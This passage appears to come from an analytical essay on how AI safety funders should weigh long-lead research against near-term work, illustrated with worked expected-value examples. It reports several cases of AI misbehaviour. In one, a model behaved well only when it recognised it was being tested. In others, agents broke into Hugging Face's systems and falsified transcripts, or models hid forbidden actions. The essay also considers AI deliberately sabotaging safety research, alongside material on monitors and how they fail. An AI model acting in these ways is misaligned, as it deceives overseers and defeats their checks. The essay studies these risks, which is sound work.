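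The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tasks mostly have clear answers, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR's staff had not been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

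Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes ten times as much research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. AI capability depends on both computing power and the efficiency of the methods that use it. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to ten because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic employees informally report that AI's help multiplies their labour by about twelve. If that help keeps growing, a simple extrapolation,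 which Cotra calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year.

None of this gives the deadline directly, since it could fall before or after the first superhuman AI researcher arrives. But faster progress brings the deadline closer, and *q* falls unless AI shortens the design's lead time by a similar factor. A funder who accepts the November forecasts and expects people to do all six years of the work at their usual speed should probably put *q* below 0.27.

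That would rule out the grant if *q* were going to stay there. The forecasts are so specific, however, that a one-year grant would end at about the time they come true or fail. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives during the year, in which case the design will certainly be late. If it does not arrive, the funder will put the chance of being ready in time at 40 per cent. On average *q* is only 0.2, but the grant is worth:

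0.5 × (32 × 0.4 − 8.5) − 1 = 1.15

The grant still breaks even when the funder is 77 per cent sure that the superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The weakest assumption is that *q* is 40 per cent. If the forecasts are wrong by only two or three years, a six-year design would still be late, and a funder who would put *q* at 0.25 after an uneventful 2027 should not make the grant.

The funder would also need a better source of news than company announcements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The first measure would be especially useful to a funder deciding on follow-on funding, particularly if outside evaluators checked it.

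### Which timelines should a funder plan for?

A scenario can deserve a funder's attention because it is likely, or because money would do an unusual amount of good if it happened. Forethought's January 2026 research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* calls the amount of good money would do in a scenario leverage, and compares it across three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

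People who favour planning for short timelines often point out that the risk of AI taking control is higher and fewer people have had time to work on it. Forethought's reply is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, so one has to multiply the reduction in risk by the value of that future. Two of its researchers separately estimated the chances of avoiding four other kinds of failure:

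- a handful of people seizing nearly all power
- a catastrophe such as a war or an engineered pandemic
- power going to people whose values are not good enough
- a failure to reflect well or to reach fair compromises

The two researchers each multiplied the four chances together for each date. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of four or five, but both are higher for 2035, by 29 and 54 per cent. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

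Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well be able to contribute in time, and should plan for the shorter timelines. If AI research is automated by 2027, skilled people are scarcer than money, and there is little time to train more. Funders would therefore struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, but over a decade they could build up organisations and new research fields. Progress after automation would probably also be slower if automation came around 2035, so funders might have time to pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety research. Forethought therefore advises them to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

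This somewhat supports long-lead designs, which can succeed only if there is time. It also affects the 400 in the worked example, which should be the design's value in a world where it arrives before the deadline. If such worlds are 30 to 50 per cent better and nothing else differs, the value rises to between 520 and 600, and the break-even *q* falls from 0.30 to between 0.20 and 0.23. But Forethought expects governments and other donors to spend more on the problem if they have longer to notice it, so one more safety design might add less.

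The estimates are fragile. The researchers stress that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 scenario first. Leverage also has to be multiplied by probability, which has shifted since January. If a funder now gives the 2027 scenario 60 per cent and the 2035 scenario 25 per cent, money would have to reduce risk by about 1.6 to 1.9 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 to make planning for 2035 the better choice. That is possible for a large fund that has run out of good ways to spend quickly, but less clear for a small one, which could easily place another $500,000 in near-term work.

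### How much time a slowdown could buy

The November forecasts for both milestones assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but some of the people developing AI would like to. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026).

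Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that had trained a new leading model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on more capable models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

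These delays are very small for a long-lead design. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting periods into the AI Futures Project's model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the original example, the design needs six years and the deadline is three years away, so four months would close a little over a tenth of the gap. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would leave the design at least a year late.

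Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate for safety in general, and would prefer to stop. Lifland and colleagues also want a halt across the industry, followed by an international agreement. An agreement that lasted several years would change the calculation for long-lead designs completely. Suppose that the design has no chance of being ready in time without one, and a 60 per cent chance with one. If *r* is the probability that an agreement is in place when the funder has to decide about the follow-on funding, the grant is worth:

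10.7*r* − 1

This is positive if *r* is above about 9 per cent. A funder who is certain that AI will arrive too soon without a slowdown can therefore still have a reason to make the grant, to prepare for a slowdown that probably will not happen.

It is hard to judge whether 9 per cent is realistic within a year. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled but may move after the Democrats take control of Congress in January, perhaps against White House opposition. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of an agreement to stop. A multi-year halt would require both countries to take part and a way to check compliance. A domestic limit on the pace of AI development looks considerably more likely, but it would do little for a design that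 is three years late.

### MIRI's turn from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent years on long-lead research before deciding that the results would probably come too late. It did much to create agent foundations, and Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* while they worked there. In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It kept some technical research, but had become more pessimistic that this work would succeed in time unless policy provided a delay. In June 2024 it announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, whose members planned to continue independently.

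Short timelines were only part of the reason. In 2020, MIRI had already reported that the main research directions it began in 2017 had largely failed. In the terms of the worked example, its leaders had lowered their estimates of both the chance that the research would work and the chance that it would be ready in time. Together, these changes reduce the grant's value more than either does alone. The grant is worth 8.25 with a 5 per cent chance of working and no deadline, and it just breaks even with a 10 per cent chance and *q* at 0.3. With a 5 per cent chance and *q* at 0.3, the follow-on funding is worth about 36 before costs after a promising result. That is less than the 50 it costs, so the funder should not make the grant.

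MIRI was deciding how its own leaders and staff should spend their time, and it could move them to policy work that it thought more urgent. An outside funder with $500,000 may not have the same alternative. The research also still has a use under MIRI's strategy, since the halt MIRI wants is meant to give researchers time to solve the technical problem. A funder who thinks such a halt is reasonably likely might want some researchers already working when it begins, even though a one-year grant would still be a poor test of agent foundations.

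## The case for funding only near-term work

MIRI gave up most of its technical research for policy work. Other people who expect short timelines still want safety research, but on the kind of AI that companies already build. To conclude that long-lead designs should get no money at all, a funder would need four premises:

- The deadline will come before long-lead designs are ready.
- Dangerous AI will come from the present way of building systems, so research on present systems will carry over to it.
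- Developers will not switch to a different design in time, even if one is ready.
- Each researcher who works on a long-lead design is lost to work that would help now.

A design is useful only if it is ready in time and a developer adopts it, so moderate doubts about each combine into a larger one. Suppose a working design has a 50 per cent chance of being ready in time, and developers would then have a 50 per cent chance of using it. The chance of both is 25 per cent, below the roughly 30 per cent at which the grant in the worked example breaks even. From here on, *q* is the chance that a working design is both ready in time and used.

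### Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) sets out a safety plan based on assumptions close to these. Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, imagines a company that expects to build AI able to replace its top researchers by 2027. The company will follow his plan but will not accept a delay of more than three months. He assumes no major breakthrough in alignment, so the company has only better versions of present tools. He also assumes no paradigm change, so the dangerous system has the same basic architecture as today's language models, with much more reinforcement learning after pretraining.

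The plan has two minimum goals. Nobody should be able to steal the model, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research should not be scheming successfully, meaning that it should not be working against its developers without their noticing. Hobbhahn sorts the work into two layers. He thinks any plan without the first would probably end very badly. It covers:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful to what they are doing
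- monitoring that reasoning, and models' actions, in much more detail
- controlling models whose reasoning people cannot read
- understanding how scheming develops
- better tests and strong security

The second layer has lower priority, but he expects it to reduce risk substantially. He says a great plan would also contain third, fourth and fifth layers, but he leaves them out because he is assuming so little progress.

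Hobbhahn gives a ranking and does not say that work outside the first layer is worthless. His assumptions are also deliberately conservative. A company with two years left is right to make a plan that works without a breakthrough, but a funder deciding whether to pay for research can't start by assuming that the research will fail.

### Why two interpretability teams changed direction

The two largest changes of priority in interpretability seem to support the near-term case only in part. Both teams had been trying to understand networks completely, and their reasons for changing priorities were mixed.

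Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that try to break a model's internal activity into separate, meaningful parts. The team measured how accurately these parts reconstructed the original activity, but later decided that this had taught it little. On practical tasks, sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. But when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or change, much simpler methods did better, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* by Neel Nanda, the team's leader.

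The team was influenced a good deal by a case involving Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in a set of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers measured how its internal activity differed between prompts that suggested a test and prompts that suggested real use, then subtracted that difference. The model then misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases, although most versions of the method gave between 0 and 5 per cent (James Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). The researchers had found a serious flaw in the tests with a crude method and a very incomplete understanding of the model.

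The DeepMind team also gives weight to timelines of two to five years. But it says it would want quick feedback from practical tasks even if human-level AI were 20 years away, so its change of direction is mostly a judgement about how to do research. It wants work to pay off within about ten years, which leaves room for a six-year design. It calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and agrees that some researchers in the field should follow their curiosity. The team tries to judge within two weeks whether an idea is promising, but accepts that research on new architectures needs longer. This supports using tests and stopping points, which can be built into an exploratory grant.

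Anthropic's team mostly works to a shorter horizon of 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training to new situations.

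Some tools for interpreting a model's internal activity are impressive. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

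### Designs that would arrive too late

The November forecasts give this premise its best support, because they leave people too little time to finish a six-year design.

But the premise is about long-lead designs in general, and a funder has to decide about a particular one. Some designs need two years and others need twenty. Parts of a design may be ready early, and AI may be able to do some of the remaining work.

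Anthropic has faced a similar decision about its own security. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes ambitious "moonshot" projects, one of which concerns isolated networks. After initial discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It still planned to complete the first phase to reach a more confident and better-grounded view. This doesn't prove that the choice was right, but it shows that a company with short timelines can expect a project to be late and still pay for a cheap first stage to learn more.

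### Whether dangerous systems will resemble present ones

If very capable AI is only two or three years away, a new method has little time to overtake the present one. Hobbhahn sees no fundamental obstacle to automating top AI researchers with current methods. The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to today's language models if timelines are short. The team thinks studying the best current systems is sensible even if the methods change later.

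This premise is in some tension with the reason for short timelines, which is that the forecasters expect AI to greatly speed up AI research. If AI researchers can do several years of work in a few months, they may find a different way of building AI before the deadline, and the most dangerous systems could then be built that way.

Even without such a change, near-term tools that are usable on present systems may not be usable on the next ones. Monitoring is easiest when a model writes its reasoning down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood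 and that some of the most useful could degrade. Near-term researchers can adapt, and Anthropic's team is working on monitors that read internal activity partly for this reason.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a broader objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025). He argued that most of the danger comes from later systems, which will be far more capable than the first ones that could do serious harm. Work that controls the early systems may not reduce the danger from the later ones. Developers might get through the early period safely, wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem, and then build something their methods could not handle.

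Nanda accepts part of this. James Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that Nanda doubts any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment. Commenters on the DeepMind post debated a similar point. One complained that much of the field no longer aims to solve the whole problem, and argued that nobody could have foreseen the effects of Newton's mechanics by asking what would be useful in ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

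The disagreement is about whether most of the danger comes from the first dangerous systems or from later ones. If it comes from the first, there is a strong case for spending most of the money on near-term work. If it comes from later systems, near-term work is still needed to reach that point safely, but somebody also has to work on making the later systems safe.

That further research need not involve a new kind of AI. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano runs, does long-lead theoretical work on neural networks. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the intended method:

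1. Watch a network during training and detect structure as it forms.
2. Use that structure to estimate mathematically how the network will behave.
3. From this, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the network to reduce that probability.

If the method worked, developers could estimate the risk of a catastrophic action without having seen the model take one. It is far from ready, but it would be more useful if dangerous AI came from current techniques. Christiano does not have long timelines. In November he said he saw a material risk that AI that might win a conflict with humanity would exist within 6 to 18 months.

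### Whether developers would use a new design

Even a finished design would have to compete with methods that companies have already spent enormous sums on. A company that rejects a delay of more than three months will not rebuild its main product around an unfamiliar architecture. Cost is also a serious obstacle. The DeepMind team reports some progress on networks built to be easy to interpret, but sees no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

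This premise is probably the hardest to answer for a complete replacement. If the design has a 60 per cent chance of being ready and developers have a 10 per cent chance of adopting it, *q* is 0.06, and the grant is not worth making even if timelines turn out to be fairly long. A funder who considers only whether the research can be finished will badly overestimate the grant's value.

The case for funding only near-term work is much weaker against designs that developers could add to their existing systems. LawZero's Predictor could act as a guardrail on another company's agent, ARC's method would work during ordinary training, and a provably safe DNA synthesiser would require no change to the AI. A developer would still have to pay for a guardrail and accept that it would block some actions, but could try it on one product first and remove it if it failed.

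Sometimes a change that improves safety also improves performance. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an early image-recognition network whose last layer contained almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. Engineers later changed the architecture of such networks to help the deeper layers learn, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret, with the same training data and model size. Nobody had to persuade the engineers to make networks more transparent. Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding large language models are also much better than researchers had feared, but he calls this a working hypothesis, and the evidence from the largest models comes from preliminary audits.

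Near-term work also needs developers' cooperation. Hobbhahn wants them to accept up to twice the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times in high-stakes ones, to keep models' reasoning readable. He admits that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also refuse this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said its monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitoring was not running. A funder should therefore have the same doubts about whether companies will adopt a monitoring project, though a company can usually switch on a monitor much faster than it can change how it builds models.

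### Whether the researchers would otherwise do near-term work

Plenty of near-term work remains. In January 2025, Hobbhahn thought that nobody had tried very hard to make even simple monitors work in practice, and wanted about a hundred times as much research on control. If a talented researcher who could do this work spends a year on definitions of agency instead, the loss may be much greater than a year's salary.

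The worked example measures cost by the near-term work that the same money would buy. If researchers are scarcer than money, the funder should also ask what these particular people would otherwise do. Suppose they would all do near-term work worth three times what the funder pays them. The grant then costs 3 units instead of 1, and the follow-on funding costs 150 instead of 50. The net value becomes:

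32*q* − 28.5

The grant is now worth making only if *q* is above 0.89, which is unrealistic for a six-year design. But if only a third of the researchers would otherwise do near-term work, and the rest would stay in fields such as pure mathematics, the average loss falls back to 1 and 50, and the break-even *q* falls back to about 0.30.

The premise that *each* researcher doing long-lead work is one fewer for near-term work is clearly too strong. People who are good at proving theorems are not always good at running experiments on large models. The DeepMind team advises researchers to choose problems according to their comparative advantage, which might lead a mathematician to work on verification. But a mathematician might also be excellent at near-term work after a few months of practice, so a funder shouldn't simply accept an applicant's claim to be suited to nothing else. Asking applicants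 what they will do without the grant would help.

Long-lead work does displace some near-term work, and organisations with limited staff have to choose between them. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its moonshot projects from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for a different goal, which it expected to benefit safety more. Its own staff could do either job, so the long-lead work had to wait. A funder could likewise delay a grant that would take people from urgent work, but still make one that would bring new people into the field.

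### Hedging against the failure of near-term work

Besides comparing the value of individual grants, a funder has to consider how near-term and long-lead work combine, because a long-lead design is worth most if near-term work fails.

Suppose near-term work has a 60 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe by itself, and a usable alternative design would also be enough to prevent one. These figures are illustrative, and assume for now that the two fail independently and that there is no usable alternative yet. A near-term grant that raises the 60 per cent to 61 adds one point to the overall chance of safety. An alternative makes a difference only in the 40 per cent of cases where near-term work fails. To do as much good, a grant must therefore raise the chance of having a usable alternative by 2.5 points:

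0.4 × 2.5 = 1

The more likely near-term work is to succeed, the more a long-lead grant must achieve to match it. If the funder gives near-term work a 90 per cent chance of success, a long-lead grant must raise its own design's chance by 10 percentage points to match a one-point gain in near-term work's chance. If the funder gives near-term work a 20 per cent chance, 1.25 points are enough.

A funder who values a working design at 400 units is treating it as worth $200 million of near-term work. The design would raise the chance of safety by 40 percentage points if developers were certain to have it in time, so the funder is assuming that near-term work costs about $5 million for each point it adds. If near-term work costs more than that, the design is worth more than 400 units.

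Near-term and long-lead work will probably not fail independently. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and near-term work succeeds 40 per cent of the time if progress is fast and 80 per cent if it is slow. The average is still 60 per cent. But if the long-lead design can be ready only when progress is slow, it arrives when people are least likely to need it, because near-term work fails in only a fifth of those cases. A grant must now add 5 percentage points to the chance that the design is ready to match one point added to the chance that near-term work succeeds.

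Developers may also be more likely to use the design when near-term work is more likely to fail. Perhaps models stop writing down their reasoning, monitoring gets much worse, and only then do developers become willing to try something else. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of this, near-term work succeeds 40 per cent of the time if it happens and 80 per cent if it does not, and developers would use the design only if it happens. Near-term work then fails in 60 per cent of the cases where they use the design, so about 1.7 points are enough.

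The table applies the three cases to the worked example, with *q* at 0.5 in each.

| How the failures are related | Points the alternative must add to match one point of near-term success | Net value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| The design is ready only if progress is slow | 5 | −1 |
| Developers use the design only if monitoring gets worse | 1.7 | 14.5 |

The design's chance of working, its cost and the average success of near-term work are the same in every row. In the middle row, the funder should refuse the follow-on funding even after a promising result. A funder who calls a long-lead grant a hedge should therefore be able to describe a plausible case in which near-term work fails but the design is still ready and gets used.

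Near-term projects also need to be checked for correlated failures. Nanda argues that an imperfect safeguard is still useful if it catches some problems and its failures are not closely correlated with those of other safeguards. Hobbhahn similarly wants a better version of his plan, with measures chosen to cover one another's weaknesses. Five monitors that all read a model's written reasoning may fail together if that reasoning is misleading. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity would be a better hedge against this than a sixth monitor of the same text.

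Wentworth's objection changes the calculation more fundamentally, because it implies that solving only the early problem or only the later one may not be enough. Suppose near-term work has a 60 per cent chance of getting the world safely past the early systems, and there is then a 10 per cent chance that somebody has a method that works for the later ones. The chance of both is 6 per cent. Raising the near-term chance by one point brings the total to 6.1 per cent, while raising the later chance by one point brings it to 6.6 per cent. A point of progress on the later problem therefore adds six times as much, and it adds more as near-term work improves. A long-lead design has this advantage only if it keeps working on systems far more capable than today's, which nobody has yet shown for guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI or anything in agent foundations.

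## Leaving unfinished research for AI systems to complete

The analysis so far assumes that people must do all the work on a design before the deadline. But many of those who expect short timelines do so because they think AI will soon be able to do research, which could include safety research that people have left unfinished. Handover means passing such research to AI systems that continue it much faster. If it works, a design that needs six years of human work could be ready in less than three.

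### Two arguments for handover

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful if people can give it to a capable AI as a starting point. If interpretability and control are the only safety research anyone has described well, people can direct AI systems to work on those, but they must trust the AI's own judgement about what else to pursue. With a half-developed theory of agency, people could direct AI systems to work on that too.

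Nesov therefore thinks it reasonable to prioritise some research that people alone would need decades to make practical. The main examples are agent foundations and decision theory. The better people already understand such research, the better they can direct an AI to continue it, so researchers should make as much partial progress as they can in the years or months they have left. Unlike the earlier calculations, this argument holds even if the deadline is unlikely to be far away.

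Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, made a similar argument about fundamental interpretability, such as new ways of breaking a network's activity into parts. If timelines are short because AI will automate AI research, the same automation should fit decades of interpretability research into months or years. He expects interpretability to be about as easy to automate as other AI research, and perhaps easier because it depends less on hardware. The research would then finish sooner, roughly making up for the shorter timeline.

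Suppose dangerous AI is ten years of human research away and a safety design is eight. At human speed, the design is ready two years before dangerous AI arrives. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the design takes 0.8 years and dangerous AI takes one year, so the design is still ready first. But an equal speed-up doesn't help a design that would have been finished too late at human speed. If dangerous AI were only five years of human research away, it would arrive before the design at either speed.

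Safety research may also speed up less than other AI research. If it becomes only five times as fast while other AI research becomes ten times as fast, the design takes 1.6 years and misses the one-year deadline. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Capabilities research is easier to automate because it gives clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model.

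Hardware limits could favour theoretical safety work, as Heimersheim suggests. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making an AI company's staff four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast, presumably because experiments also need computing power. A design that mostly needs definitions and proofs could gain more from the same amount of AI labour, while LawZero's Predictor would probably gain less because it needs training runs at increasing scales.

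### Work that does not get faster

If a design has eight years of work left when AI researchers take over, and they work ten times as fast as people, they finish in 0.8 years. But if two of those eight years of work cannot be sped up, the other six take 0.6 years and the total is 2.6 years.

The table shows what one more year of human groundwork before the handover achieves, and what happens if AI works a hundred times as fast as people.

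| Extra human groundwork | Time to finish, AI 10 times as fast | Time to finish, AI 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 2.06 years |
| One year on parts that AI speeds up | 2.5 years | 2.05 years |
| One year on parts that AI does not speed up | 1.6 years | 1.06 years |

A year of groundwork saves a full year on the parts that AI does not speed up, but only about five weeks on the parts it makes ten times as fast. If capable AI researchers are available in one year and the deadline is in three, they have two years to finish. The design is then ready in time only if people spend the first year on the slow parts. Without that groundwork, it would be about three weeks late even if AI did the other parts a hundred times as fast as people.

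The figures assume that the slow and fast parts are done one after the other. If they can be done at the same time, the whole design takes two years, and extra groundwork on the fast parts saves no time. The figures also assume that more money can't shorten the two years of slow work. If ten experts could review different parts of a specification at once, for example, the funder could speed up the review by hiring them.

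Some work is slow because it depends on events that take time. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, much of which involves collecting data on very slow processes. AI could analyse the data quickly, but couldn't go back and collect twenty years of measurements that nobody had taken. For a safety design, the slow parts might include trials with real users, a regulator's review, or getting specialists to agree on what a definition of harm should cover. Nobody has measured how much of any long-lead design depends on slow events, so the two years in the example could easily be six months or five years.

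### Who would put AI to work on the design

Even a design that AI could finish quickly will stay unfinished if it isn't selected, as Nikola Jurkovic pointed out in the top-rated reply to Nesov. Either the leaders of an AI company must choose the research direction, or they must let AI agents choose and the agents must pick it. Jurkovic therefore thinks researchers should concentrate on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Without those, AI researchers will probably never take up the work, and it will have been wasted.

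Jurkovic also expects a period in which AI agents are very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it. Companies may then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and are more likely to hire people with recognised credentials or good relations with the company. Jurkovic also advises researchers to leave engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap, but admits that the advice can conflict, since a working prototype may be the best way to convince a company that an idea is serious.

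Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter. Several companies have models near the frontier, and as long as one of them sells access, outside researchers can direct AI to whatever they like. On this view, outside researchers should spend their time learning to use AI systems to do research well, and worry much less about persuading the companies.

Lucas Teixeira objected that AI companies control the computing power. Once AI can automate research, they may use much more of that power for their own projects, and outsiders could not compete. Finishing research quickly does not help if dangerous AI is built first. Wentworth answered that building AI and using it are different skills, so at least some companies would still have a commercial reason to sell access. He also doubted that computing power would limit safety research at all.

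Thane Ruthenis suggested several reasons why companies might stop selling their best models to the general public. The models might be too useful for cyberattacks, or companies might make more money by keeping them for their own businesses. Companies might also sell them only to large, wealthy customers whose identities they had checked. If progress accelerates, being 90 days behind could mean using a far weaker model.

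Wentworth has been right so far about small projects. Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to verify a protocol, and academics have run frontier agents on research questions for thousands of dollars. But the largest projects may need more than a small grant can buy. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for one project at Anthropic. A team planning a handover would be wise to ask at least one company for access before needing it, and a funder who gives the team no credit for doing so probably underestimates how much it matters.

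### Whether people could trust the AI's work

One commenter, Kajus, accepted Nesov's argument only if people could trust the future AI and be confident that it really wanted to help. Another, Haiku, thought people could not trust it, because it would be misaligned and harder to correct as it became more powerful. Haiku also argued that safety research starts well behind capabilities research and could not overtake it even from an equal start.

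Leaving research for AI systems to finish requires a period when they are good enough to complete it but not yet both able and willing to sabotage it. Nobody knows whether there will be such a period or how long it would last. A model acting to preserve its own goals might deliberately do poor work on methods for detecting those goals, even while doing excellent work on better chips.

Proofs require less trust in the AI system that writes them than other kinds of research do. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense when it attempts a proof, because a proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, and it would reject a deliberately false proof in the same way.

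A dishonest AI could propose a definition of harm with a gap in it, then give a valid proof that a system never causes harm under that definition. People could catch this only if they understood the definition well enough to notice the gap. A commenter called Mis-Understandings concluded that the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach, so that people can hand it to AI, and evidence on whether the approach will work. The commenter would not hand over research that is hard to explain or judge. David Manheim replied that AI could still usefully investigate such questions, though its work would have to meet a higher standard.

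### Whether AI would need the human work

A reply to Heimersheim raised the possibility that AI researchers would quickly reinvent everything people had done. They could repeat a year of human research in about five weeks if they worked ten times as fast, or in less than four days at a hundred times the speed. A grant that paid for a year of work on proofs would then have achieved very little, because AI could have written them itself.

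This objection is weaker for the choice of research direction. AI systems that never consider Scientist AI will not reinvent it, however fast they work, and whether they consider it depends on their own judgement or on what people tell them. Some evidence suggests that current models judge safety research badly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had safety researchers compare AI-written proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The final comparison used 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference on 60 per cent of these pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher.

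The people who made the choices might be wrong, since the test has no independent record of which proposals turned out well. The test also covers experiments rather than theory, which may be harder for both people and AI to judge. Still, it supports Nesov's claim that human judgement about directions is worth passing on, at least to models of roughly this ability.

Reinvention would not help the people supervising the work either. Another reply to Heimersheim pointed out that only the AI systems get the extra decades of research time. People must still understand the results at their own speed, or else rely on AI to tell them what the results mean. A researcher who has spent a year finding out why simple definitions of agency fail would be better able to question a new definition from an AI. That benefit depends on the researcher, so it is lost if the team breaks up when the grant ends.

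### Discounts of three and ten

Most of the participants in these discussions accept that short timelines make long-lead research less valuable to some degree. They disagree about how much.

One commenter on Heimersheim's argument was tempted to give research that depends entirely on massive acceleration by AI about a third as much priority under short timelines (perhaps under three years) as under long ones (over ten). Long timelines are strictly better for this research because they allow both years of human work and the later acceleration. The commenter also thought that AI might reinvent the early work, and that models might already be scheming when they first become useful enough to do the rest.

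Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, estimated that the work would probably be ten times less useful, partly because theorists would give up work on existing systems and policy. Charbel-Raphaël also doubted that agent foundations is heading in the right direction, and warned that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI researchers that inherited it. People who enjoy theory also have a motive to believe it will be useful.

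Both numbers are personal judgements, and neither commenter derived them from data. They do, however, fall on opposite sides of the break-even point in the worked example. If a working design is worth a third of its original 400 units, the grant is worth:

32/3 − 9.5 ≈ 1.2

If it is worth only a tenth, the funder should refuse the follow-on funding even after a promising result, so the grant is worth −1.

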